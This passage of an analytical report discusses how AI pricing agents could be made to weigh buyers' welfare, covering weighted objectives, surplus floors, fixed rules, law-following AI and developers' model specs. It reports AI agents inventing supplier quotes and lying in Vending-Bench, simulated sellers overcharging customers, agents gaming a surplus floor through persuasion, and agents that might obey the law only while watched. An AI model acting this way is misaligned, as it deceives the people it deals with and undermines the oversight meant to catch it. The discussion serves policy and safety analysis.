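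An agent should also sometimes help someone who has no claim on the firm's money. If a woman writes to a retailer's agent to ask why a heater she bought elsewhere smells of burning, the agent should tell her to switch it off and unplug it. She could be in danger, and though the advice earns the retailer nothing, it costs almost nothing to give. Very few owners would object, and an agent that stayed silent because she wasn't a customer would have misunderstood what they wanted.

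## Turning a welfare standard into an objective, a limit or a rule

A developer who wants a pricing agent to treat buyers better has three main options: add buyers' gains to what the agent maximises, let it maximise profit subject to a minimum level of consumer surplus, or forbid particular acts however profitable they are. The mug retailer illustrates how the results differ. As before, it has no rivals, pays 2 for each mug and sells 10 − P thousand mugs at a price of P.

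### Adding buyers' gains to the objective

Let λ be how much the agent values one unit of consumer surplus when a unit of profit counts for 1. The agent then maximises profit plus λ times consumer surplus:

(P − 2)(10 − P) + λ(10 − P)² / 2

A slightly higher price brings in more on each of the 10 − P units still sold. It also loses the margin of P − 2 on each sale the retailer no longer makes, and it costs buyers the same amount that the retailer gains on the units they still buy. At the best price these effects cancel out:

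(10 − P) − (P − 2) − λ(10 − P) = 0

Solving for P gives

P = (10(1 − λ) + 2) / (2 − λ)

| λ | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.43 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| 0.75 | 3.60 | 20.5 | 10.2 | 30.7 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 32.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 39.5 | −7.9 | 31.6 |

The first increases in λ cost the retailer little. Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 costs it about 0.3 and gives buyers about 2.4, while raising λ from 0.75 to 1 costs it 10.2 and gives buyers 11.5. At λ = 1 the agent maximises total surplus, and the retailer has nothing left to pay its rent. Above 1 the agent sells below cost, and at 1.2 it gives the mugs away and the retailer loses 20.

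This is awkward for anyone who accepts the distributional argument, which gives profit a weight w below 1. That is the same as setting λ above 1, since λ = 1/w. When the agent maximizes an objective with such a weight, the retailer loses money on every mug, because even a w of 0.99 produces a price of 1.92. If the weight is used only to test single acts, it stops the agent from withholding refunds and does little else.

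If λ is below 1, withholding a refund of 20 raises the objective by 20 − 20λ. Any weight that leaves the retailer a profit on its mugs therefore also gives the agent a reason to keep the refund, so no single value of λ gets both decisions right.

### Pricing by a socially minded AI company

Economists have derived the same kind of price for companies that sell AI. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, start from Lerner's rule for a profit-maximising seller:

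(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

Here MC is the cost of one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the company also gives the welfare of households a weight of μ, regardless of how that welfare is distributed, the right-hand side becomes (1 − μ)/ε. In the mug market ε is P/(10 − P), and substituting this gives the price formula above, with μ in place of λ.

Lehr and Restrepo imagine a company with a monopoly over an AI that can do the work of one occupation at half the cost. They calculate its best price for each of 525 US occupations, assuming 4% of the affected labour moves to other work each year. A company that maximizes only profit charges about 32% above cost at first and 50% in the long run, once workers have stopped competing with it. With a μ of 0.5, the markup falls to about 15% at first and 20% in the long run.

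Adding a concern for poorer households hardly changes these results. US cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers, but their households are on average at the 42nd percentile of income, so protecting their wages is an ineffective way to help the poorest people. Avoiding job disruption matters more as a goal, and it raises the price. A company that weighs only profit and job stability charges more at first than one that only maximises profit, to slow the replacement of workers.

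Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the best thing a socially minded AI company with market power can do is not use that power, except perhaps in the very short run. (Restrepo sits on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company.) The company in their model sells AI and knows its costs and demand, whereas a retailer's agent has to estimate demand. But the result about jobs still applies. If a developer adds workers' or rivals' losses to an agent's objective, the agent may charge buyers more.

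### Agents with social objectives

The closest thing to a test of λ = 1 is a simulation that used a prompt, reported by Erlei and Meub (2026) in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They simulated a market like medicine or financial advice, in which the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. The four sellers and four customers all ran on GPT-5.1. Each customer was equally likely to have a small problem, which a treatment costing the seller 2 would solve, or a big one, which needed a treatment costing the seller 6. Solving either problem was worth 10 to the customer.

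Sellers prompted to maximise their own payoff nearly always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, while those prompted to "maximize the total payoff of yourself and Player B" rarely cheated. The figures below are totals over 16 rounds. The selfish sellers' figures come from markets where customers couldn't recognise a seller they had used before. Whether customers could recognise sellers made little difference to the other group.

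| Sellers' objective | Sellers' income | Customers' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 84 | 160 | 244 |
| Total payoff | −60 | 405 | 345 |

The highest possible total was 384, so the social objective did well by the total welfare standard, but it caused the sellers heavy losses. Once a customer has agreed to buy, the price only moves money between customer and seller, so an agent that maximizes the total has no reason to cover its costs. Sellers instructed to pursue only fairness reached almost the same total without ruinous prices, though they gave more customers an expensive treatment they didn't need.

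Training might set an agent's priorities more firmly than a prompt does. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. They trained a "rational" version to pursue its own payoff and a "moral" version to give a weight of 0.5 to what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

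The weights the models learned differed from those in their training examples. Lu and colleagues estimated the learned weights from the models' choices in several games and got about 0.41 for the moral version and 0.17 for the rational one, whose training examples used 0. A developer who trains an agent with λ = 0.5 therefore can't assume the agent will act on 0.5.

Lu and colleagues then put pairs of agents in the market Fish and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93.

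| Pair of agents | Price with the profit-focused prompt | Price with the prompt encouraging experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral version charged the least with both prompts, but its training objective doesn't explain why. The objective didn't include buyers' gains, and two sellers who ask what would earn them the most if both acted alike should arrive at the monopoly price. The lower prices may be a side effect of the training, and they may not be reliable, because there were only three runs per pair and prompt.

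Nobody seems to have trained or instructed a pricing agent to maximise profit plus a fraction of consumer surplus. Such an experiment would be easy to score, because the formula gives the price the agent should charge for a mug.

### A floor under consumer surplus

With a floor, the agent's only goal is still profit, but it rejects any price that would reduce consumer surplus below a baseline. For an unchanged mug, the agent charges the baseline price or 6, whichever is lower.

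| Baseline | Consumer surplus required | Agent's price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current price of 6 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Human manager's price of 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Competitive price of 2 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

The same consumer welfare standard can therefore leave the retailer with all of its profit or none. The current price is easy to look up, but the retailer could raise it to 6 the week before installing the agent.

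A human manager's price is a more appealing benchmark because it reflects the reasonable idea that customers shouldn't lose out when a firm replaces a person with software. A manager might charge 5 out of habit, or to avoid annoying regular customers. But the retailer has an incentive to claim that its manager would have charged 6. New products have no history of human pricing to check this against, and after a few years of software pricing, nobody will know what a manager would have charged for the older ones either.

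The floor also causes problems when costs change. If the cost of a mug rises to 7 while the baseline price stays at 6, the retailer loses 1 on every mug. The agent can't stop selling mugs either, because buyers would then lose their whole surplus of 8. A workable floor has to allow for higher costs. When costs fall, the floor doesn't help buyers. If a mug's cost drops from 2 to 1, an agent with a baseline price of 5 keeps charging 5, and the retailer keeps the whole saving. An agent with λ = 0.5 would cut its price from 4.67 to 4.

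A baseline that follows the agent's own prices gives the agent a reason to start high, as a German petrol rule shows. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations in Germany have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) models a station that doesn't know how strong demand will be later in the day.

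The same thing can happen with mugs. Suppose demand in each half of the selling day is equally likely to be normal, at 10 − P, or weak, at 4 − P, and that today it is weak in the first half. An agent free to raise its price later would charge 3. An agent that can't does best to start at 6 and sell nothing until the second half, because if it started at 3, it couldn't charge more when demand recovered. The early buyers lose their surplus of 0.5 and nobody gains.

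If weak demand were 6 − P, the rule would help buyers. The agent would start at 4.67 instead of 4, but it could not charge more if demand picked up, and buyers would be 2 better off on average. So the same limit can help or hurt buyers depending on how much demand varies.

Denter compared petrol prices in Berlin in the two weeks before and after the German rule began. The average price was higher afterwards at every hour of the day, although crude oil was about 1 cent cheaper. The comparison is too short to rule out other causes, and Denter cites a study of a similar Austrian rule that found lower prices. Still, an agent whose floor is its own last price would have good reason to avoid a clearance sale.

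### Why consumer surplus works better as a limit than as a goal

An agent whose goal is to maximize consumer surplus would give no weight to profit, but if consumer surplus is only a limit, profit is ignored only when deciding which acts to block. This answers much of Heyer's complaint about the standard. Competition law works similarly. Farrell and Katz write that it "does not maximize but protects", and point out that merger policy mostly tries to stop a measure of welfare from falling.

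Total surplus is a more sensible goal, at least for a government. But it is a weak limit on a firm's agent because it permits pure transfers, such as withholding a customer's refund.

A floor under consumer surplus would usually stop an agent from withholding a refund. But if the floor applies to customers as a group, the agent can keep one person's refund of 20 and make up for it with discounts to others. An agent that knew what each buyer would pay could also leave buyers the combined 8 they have at a price of 6, split among them in any way, and take the other 24 for the retailer. A floor for each customer would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't raise any price, even to cover a small increase in costs. Nobody seems to have tested a pricing agent with either kind of floor.

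### Rules about particular acts

Fixed rules avoid most of this arithmetic. The table takes three that would have prevented much of the misconduct in Vending-Bench.

| Rule | Standard it serves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Make no agreements with rivals on price | Consumer welfare, and total welfare where higher prices reduce sales | Matching a rival's price without an agreement, or a monopoly price of 6 |
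| Make no false claims | Neither reliably, though trust may raise total surplus over time | True but misleading statements, and hard bargaining |
| Pay every valid refund | Consumer welfare, since total surplus is unchanged | Slow replies, tiring forms and a narrow reading of "valid" |

Since a lie to a supplier can pass both standards, the rule against false claims rests mainly on the duty not to deceive people.

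Sellers bound by a narrow rule can shift to misconduct the rule doesn't cover. In one version of Erlei and Meub's market, sellers had to solve the customer's problem. Every customer entered the market, whatever objective the sellers had, but profit-seeking sellers still overcharged when they could. In another version, sellers could charge only for the treatment they had given. Sellers with no stated objective raised their prices and kept giving the cheap treatment to people who needed the expensive one. When customers couldn't recognise individual sellers, total income over 16 rounds was 129 with this rule and 234 without it; when they could, it was 242 with the rule and 322 without.

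These restrictions were built into the market, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would obey a written rule. Instructions not to collude have had mixed results. But the experiment does suggest that a rule should cover the whole harm. For example, "Pay valid refunds within three days and never discourage a valid claim" leaves less room for evasion than "pay valid refunds".

The designs can also be combined. A retailer could forbid its agent from lying, making price agreements or withholding refunds, and let it set ordinary prices for profit with a λ of perhaps 0.25. The rules would block harmful transfers that a low λ would permit, and λ would lower the monopoly price that the rules allow. In the mug market, this would reduce the retailer's profit by about 2% and raise consumer surplus by about 30%.

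### What the agent knows and how it could cheat

An agent that can find the most profitable price can use the same data to find the best price under the weighted objective, for any λ between 0 and 1. This is because buyers' loss from a small price rise is the size of the rise times the quantity they buy, and that quantity is in the sales records. The agent needs to know much more when the product changes, because it must estimate what the change is worth to buyers. To weight buyers by income, it would also have to guess their incomes.

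The retailer knows its costs better than anyone, so it can easily misreport them. Suppose a developer sells the retailer an agent with λ = 0.5, which should charge 4.67. If the retailer tells the agent that a mug costs 4, perhaps by adding a share of head-office expenses, the agent will charge (5 + 4)/1.5 = 6, which is the monopoly price, even though its objective hasn't changed. A floor that allows for higher costs has the same weakness.

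An agent could also raise measured consumer surplus without helping consumers. Surplus depends on what people are willing to pay, and advertising can change that. Suppose the agent's messages persuade every buyer that the same mug is worth 1 more, so that demand becomes 11 − P. The most profitable price rises to 6.50, and measured consumer surplus rises from 8 to about 10.1. The agent has raised its price and still met the floor through persuasion alone. A developer could reduce this risk by measuring surplus with demand from before the campaign, but this would also ignore real improvements to the product.

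When a retailer has rivals, it matters whose surplus its agent counts. In the charger market, two retailers share 100 buyers, and if both cut their price from 6 to 3, each loses 150 a day. An agent that counts the 300 gained by all 100 buyers prefers the lower price whenever λ is above 0.5. If it counts only the 150 gained by its own 50 customers, λ has to be above 1. The retailer's sales records cover only its own customers, so a developer who used the most convenient data would build an agent far more willing to collude. In either case, the agent also has to predict how its rival will respond, which the mug formula leaves out.

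Fixed rules leave less room for this kind of cheating. An agent can still interpret a rule narrowly, but it can't evade it by adjusting a demand forecast.

### What an outsider can check

Somebody who sees only the price can't tell which objective produced it. An agent charges 6 if λ is 0 and a mug costs the seller 2, if λ is 0.5 and it costs 4, or if λ is 1 and it costs 6. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in experiments on auditing pricing algorithms, where a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

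Bichler and colleagues conclude from their experiments that auditors have to examine both an agent's instructions and how a firm deploys it, including which data it receives.

Sales data can sometimes show whether buyers gained or lost. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, consider an outsider who sees prices and quantities before and after a monopolist starts charging different groups different prices, but doesn't know demand. Suppose the mug retailer used to sell 4 mugs at a price of 6 and now sells 3 at 5 and 2 at 8. Anyone who pays 8 would also have paid 6, so those buyers lost at least 4 in total. The others gained at most 1 each, or 3 in total, so buyers as a group lost at least 1.

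If the retailer instead sells 4 units at 5 and 1 at 8, that reasoning doesn't show whether buyers gained. Thereze and Vaidya also assume that the seller chose its most profitable prices, which limits what demand could have been. With a cost of 2, their formula shows that buyers gained at least 0.27. They suggest that regulators use such bounds to screen cases before a fuller study.

The method assumes profit-maximising prices, which is a serious problem here because an agent with a positive λ or a binding floor doesn't choose them. The formula would have to be reworked for such agents, which requires knowing λ or the floor. The method also assumes that demand didn't change between the two periods, which an advertising campaign would violate.

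Without any of this, an outsider can check whether an agent followed a fixed rule. Given access to the logs, they can see whether the agent invented a quote or wrote to a rival about prices, and they can check from refund records whether it paid. An auditor would also have to sample refused refunds to see whether the agent had read "valid" too narrowly.

### When many firms run the same model

If a developer supplies one model to thousands of retailers, including direct competitors, the retailers' agents will tend to make the same errors. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves, in a model of two sellers, that more closely correlated algorithms agree more often and that this lowers consumer welfare. An unusually high estimate of what a customer would pay does less damage if a rival's agent makes a different estimate and offers a lower price.

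Variety among AI systems can also protect buyers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's goals. In one example, a doctor uses medical AIs that each favour a different company's drugs. The biases cancel out on average, and competition for the doctor's decision can make the systems nearly as useful as one that fully shared the doctor's goals. This works when some weighted combination of the systems' goals is close to the user's own, which is more likely when the systems differ, so adding copies of one model with the same bias does not help. The result concerns advisers, so it applies more directly to shoppers' agents than to sellers'.

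A floor whose baseline is the market price works especially badly when agents share a model. If every mug seller's agent uses its rivals' prices as the baseline, a price of 6 at one shop justifies 6 at the next, and no agent has a reason to check whether 6 was too high to begin with. A developer could use prices from before the agents arrived, but those will be out of date within a few years.

The results of a weighted objective depend heavily on the weight, λ. If the developer sets it too low, buyers pay too much at every shop that uses the model. If only one shop uses a considerate agent, its rivals may take advantage of it. When Lu and colleagues paired a moral agent with a rational one under the profit-focused prompt, the moral agent settled on a price of about 1.68 and rarely changed it, while the rational agent charged about 1.66 and earned more. A shared λ would remove that disadvantage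 among the shops that used it.

A loophole in a fixed rule also spreads to every shop that uses the same model. If the agents learn that customers usually give up when they have to fill in a third form, all of these shops will require one. But a loophole is easier to notice in thousands of shops than in one, and the developer can close it for all of them in a single update.

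## Who should set the standard: lawmakers, developers or firms

A developer whose agent is used by thousands of shops can close a loophole in all of them with one update, and it could also decide how much they charge. Whether it should do so depends on who has the authority to limit a firm's agent. Lawmakers might set all the limits, so that the agent obeys the law and otherwise serves the firm. The developer might add duties to people outside the firm that the law doesn't impose. Or the firm might decide everything that the law leaves open.

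### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously obeys a set of human-made rules, whether or not its principal wants it to. Such an AI treats those rules as applying to it "in the same way that they would to a human".

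The main worry behind the proposal is the abuse of power. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before anyone entrusts them with government power. Setting the price of mugs matters much less, but the argument from democratic legitimacy still applies because people disagree about how much a shopkeeper's profit should count against a customer's savings. Legislators have to face voters who dislike their answer, and courts have to hear both sides when a statute is unclear, but the staff of an AI company don't have to do either.

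Law-following agents would also help where enforcement is weak. Suppose that withholding a refund of 20 is illegal, but only one customer in 500 complains to a regulator, and the fine is 1,000. The expected fine is 2 per withheld refund, so an agent that treats fines as a cost of business keeps the money. A law-following agent pays the refund even if nobody would have complained.

That advantage depends on the agent obeying the law even when it isn't monitored. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable but doubts that developers can make obedience last. An agent might comply during tests and break the law once oversight weakens.

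Strict obedience could also have odd results, because legislators wrote many laws for people who don't follow them perfectly. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 limits when a seller can charge competing business customers different prices. Federal agencies have rarely enforced it since the 1980s, and many economists think it discourages discounts. A law-following agent might refuse a café a discount that a human salesperson would readily give. Someone has to decide which laws the agent must follow strictly, which restores some of the discretion the proposal was meant to remove.

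### The law on pricing algorithms and personalised prices

US antitrust cases about pricing software mostly depend on agreements and shared information. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, and that its recommendations then kept rents high. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to use rivals' confidential data when recommending a rent, and to train its models only on confidential data at least a year old.

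Using the same software as a competitor is not illegal in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. The hotels could ignore the program's recommendations, and the claim did not rest on any pooling of their confidential data.

California has gone somewhat further. Since 1 January 2026, it has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing somebody to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. The term covers any method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law also made it easier for plaintiffs to get such cases past the first stage in court.

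A 2025 New York law bans software that coordinates rents between landlords. Another from the same year lets shops personalise prices but requires them to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't prevent a shop from charging two consumers different prices for the same product.

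In the European Union, sellers have had to tell consumers when a price has been personalised automatically since May 2022, and data protection law restricts which personal data they may use. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors make a firm responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. EU law also prohibits a dominant firm from imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices". The Commission rarely uses this power, but in 2021 it accepted an offer from the drug company Aspen to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by an average of 73%.

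| Rule | What it stops an agent from doing | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law, as in RealPage | Pricing with rivals' confidential data | Consumer welfare |
| California's algorithm law | Using a shared algorithm to collude, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Consumer welfare, and sellers' freedom to set their own prices |
| New York's rent law | Coordinating rents between landlords | Consumer welfare, for renters |
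| New York and EU disclosure rules | Personalising a price without saying so | Neither, since they protect a right to know |
| EU law on dominant firms | Charging or paying an unfair price | Fairness to customers and suppliers |

None of these rules uses total surplus as its test. EU law can exempt an agreement between firms that improves production, but only if consumers receive "a fair share" of the benefit. A firm therefore can't justify the agreement with savings it keeps for itself.

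Many of the acts that hurt buyers in the earlier examples are legal. Two agents that keep the price of a charger at 6 without agreement or contact probably break neither US nor EU law, and holding agents to the same rules as humans wouldn't change that, because humans may do the same. A lawful US monopolist may charge 6 for a mug. In New York, a shop may charge a customer 90 for a heater because it infers from her data that she is desperate, if it displays the required notice and no emergency pricing law applies.

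The law is stricter about lies. In 1952 Massachusetts' highest court let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to get a higher rent. An agent that invents a supplier's quote could therefore expose its firm to a claim for deceit. An agent that followed the law would probably be honest in most negotiations, but it wouldn't have to show any restraint on price beyond what these rules require. Legislators don't necessarily approve of everything they haven't banned, particularly when the conduct is new. But an agent that guessed at the laws they might pass would lose the democratic authority that made following the law attractive.

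### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers have begun to add their own duties. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 and uses in training, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should only take into account. It uses "principal" more broadly than a retailer would, to cover Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and the "users" who talk to it. A customer who writes to a refund agent is therefore one of Claude's principals, though with less authority than the retailer. A supplier isn't a principal, and a shopper who only sees a price on a website isn't part of the conversation.

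Askell and colleagues write that in a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but should not represent that party's interests. This closely matches the distinction between not wronging a supplier and working for the supplier's benefit. Claude should also "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", though it may withhold information. One reason they give is that Claude deals with so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

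A business can change much of Claude's behaviour without giving reasons, as long as the instruction could plausibly serve a legitimate business. It may restrict the topics Claude discusses or give it a different name and personality. If the business and a user want different things, Claude should usually side with the business. The exceptions include actively harming users, deceiving them in ways that damage their interests, and causing significant harm to third parties. Claude also shouldn't pressure users with false urgency or help a business break consumer protection law. For example, a retailer could tell Claude not to offer goodwill vouchers, but Claude shouldn't follow an instruction to lie to a customer about a refund.

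Anthropic wrote these rules for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit them. A model built only to set prices might be one.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for models that take more consequential actions. It sets out five values, which ask a model to do what people actually intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

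OpenAI gives business customers more room than Anthropic does. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults customers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists truthfulness among the defaults that explicit instructions can override. Its example is a user who wants a different factual stance, which doesn't necessarily mean a retailer may order lies to suppliers. But OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) prohibited deception by agents "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions".

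The ban on breaking the law is the firmer obstacle to an invented quote, because no customer can lift it. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October version of the spec puts more emphasis on this ban. To that extent, OpenAI has made following the law one of its own rules.

The October revision both weakened and strengthened the protection of outsiders. The 2025 version told models to choose methods that cause little disruption to users and "non-users", and no customer could override this. It is now a default that explicit instructions can override, a change Mowshowitz regrets. But under a new rule, a model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the work. For example, a refund agent forbidden to discourage valid claims couldn't have another agent write a discouraging letter.

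Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks its models to calculate consumer or total surplus. Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgement and treats honesty as close to a fixed rule. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules and a ranking of whose instructions take priority. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue it on their own. That rules out total surplus as a goal for a pricing agent unless the firm using the agent asks for it.

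Both documents have critics. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thought its constitution too difficult for the public, it should have written a more accessible version. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, criticises the moral views of the people shaping Claude's values. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so neither models nor readers learn from them what to do in hard cases. This matters for pricing because a retailer could read either document and still not know whether an agent would object to raising the price of a mug from 2 to 6.

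Written duties also don't guarantee good conduct. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 invented prices to deceive suppliers, months after Anthropic published a rule against exactly that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as intended.

### Leaving the choice to the firm

A firm knows its business better than a developer does, and customers and suppliers will sue the firm rather than the developer. It can also legitimately choose how generous to be. A shop owned by its customers might want the lowest price that covers its costs, while a charity shop might want as much profit as possible to spend on its cause. The same price limit would frustrate at least one of them.

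OpenAI said it gave business customers broad latitude partly because it trusted that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That hope is reasonable when shoppers can see how an agent behaves and go elsewhere. But competition doesn't help the mug retailer's customers, who have no other shop. It also doesn't help a supplier who never learns that a quote was false, or residents kept awake by delivery vans.

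The more basic objection to letting firms decide is that each firm would be setting limits on its own gains. Often it wouldn't even think about those limits. As the Vending-Bench prompts illustrate, owners who instruct an agent to "maximise profit" may never have considered that it might invent quotes. If the firm sets no limits, the agent falls back on whatever its developer trained it to do, so in practice the developer sets the standard for every firm that doesn't change the defaults.

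A developer could let firms make some duties stricter but not weaker. Askell and colleagues already have Claude treat requests for more caution with less suspicion than requests to unlock other behaviour. A merchant who wants to sell heaters to pensioners at cost could tell its agent to do so, but no merchant could tell its agent to give false quotes. This approach works well for honesty, where everyone can tell which direction is stricter, but less well for prices. An instruction never to charge poorer customers more sounds stricter, but an agent could follow it only by investigating which customers are poor.

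### One developer's view of fairness in thousands of shops

OpenAI's main reason for not training models to act on its own view of what is good for society is that it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is more serious for some duties than for others. A developer takes sides in a political dispute when it chooses λ, the weight an agent gives to consumer surplus when profit counts for 1, but not when it forbids inventing quotes, because hardly anyone defends a right to do that.

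Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 costs the mug retailer about 1.8 in profit and gives its buyers about 6.2. If a developer changed this one number in training and 10,000 similar shops used the model, their owners would lose about 18,000 and buyers would gain about 62,000. A legislature would have to debate such a change, and the owners could vote against it. Friedman's comparison with a tax fits the developer better than it fitted a single agent, especially if the developer doesn't tell the shops.

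The developer is still responsible if it leaves λ at 0, because buyers are then worse off than they could have been. But a shop with a λ of 0 can still decide to charge less, whereas a shop with a λ it can't change loses that choice. The developer could offer λ as a setting and explain what it does, which would answer the objection about authority, although most shops would probably leave it at 0.

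A developer may also sell to both sides of the same deal. Askell and colleagues expect Claude sometimes to negotiate against another copy of Claude. A ban on lying treats both sides alike. The retailer can no longer take 30 from a supplier with a false quote, but a café's agent can no longer take 30 from the retailer in the same way. For a firm that buys and sells in similar amounts, the ban costs little and may well save money. A weight on consumer surplus doesn't balance out like this, because it always takes from the seller.

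The developer may also run into antitrust law when its customers compete with each other. Suppose it gave every mug shop in a city an agent with the same fixed limit on prices. This could be a problem even if the limit were meant to protect buyers, because in 1982 the US Supreme Court held that competing doctors had acted illegally by agreeing on maximum fees. That case doesn't settle the matter, since the developer doesn't compete with the shops, and shops that separately buy the same software haven't necessarily agreed on anything. If the shops knew about the limit and adopted it because their rivals would, this would look more like an agreement. Rules about honesty and refunds carry much less of this risk because they don't fix prices.

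### Losing customers to a less scrupulous model

Any duty that costs firms money gives them a reason to buy an agent without it. Some could also download a model and retrain it to remove the duty. If many firms did either, developers who included the duty would lose business and outsiders would be no better protected.

How serious this is depends on how much profit the duty takes from the firm. In the mug market, a λ of 0.25 reduces profit by about 2%, a λ of 0.5 by 11%, and a λ of 0.75 by 36%. A shop might accept a 2% loss for a model that handles stock and refunds better than rival models do, but it would almost certainly not accept a 36% loss. A shop with competitors may be even less willing to give up profit, since the "moral" pricing agent that Lu and colleagues trained earned less than the "rational" one it competed with. Developers therefore have some room to protect buyers' surplus,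 but probably not much.

Honesty seems to cost firms less, judging by GPT-6 Astra's success in Vending-Bench. Suppliers who know that a model doesn't invent quotes can also match the quotes it reports without checking them, so a firm might choose that model because of its duty to be honest. This works only if suppliers know which model they are dealing with and the model is as honest as its developer promises.

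Legislation would remove much of the competitive pressure on developers to abandon their duties. If the law forbids invented quotes, a firm that uses a dishonest agent risks a lawsuit, whichever developer it buys from. The same is true of a refund rule that a regulator enforces. This is a good reason to turn developers' most important duties into law eventually, but legislators are slow, and developers must choose a default in the meantime. Competition is also a poor excuse for abandoning duties that cost developers' customers almost nothing.

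### Is an AI's objective easier to inspect than a manager's?

One argument for putting limits in the model itself is that outsiders can examine them. A human manager who refuses refunds can claim to have misunderstood the policy, and nobody can check. Developers publish rules for their models, and an auditor can give a model the same refund request a thousand times, changing only the customer's address. In March 2026 OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of its Model Spec's requirements as possible.

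Agents also leave better evidence than human buyers, who would be unlikely to write down the arithmetic behind an invented price. When Claude Opus 5.5 invented prices, Andon Labs could trace the arithmetic behind them.

But the published objective isn't necessarily the one the model has learned. OpenAI says the two can differ because training lags behind the rules, teaches behaviour that conflicts with them, or misses unusual cases. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The models that Lu and colleagues trained, for example, didn't learn quite the weights they were meant to.

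The deploying firm's instructions are usually private as well. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI allows, but not what the mug retailer has told its agent to do. Customers may not know that such instructions exist. OpenAI also hides some models' raw reasoning from the businesses that use them. An auditor would need access to the instructions, the records and a working copy of the agent, which only the firm, the developer or a court can provide.

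Askell and colleagues concede that relying on a model's judgement makes its conduct harder to predict and evaluate than clear rules would. An auditor can check whether an agent had a real quote for the price it cited. It is much harder to check whether the agent gave a supplier's interests appropriate weight, and not much easier than checking the same thing for a human manager.
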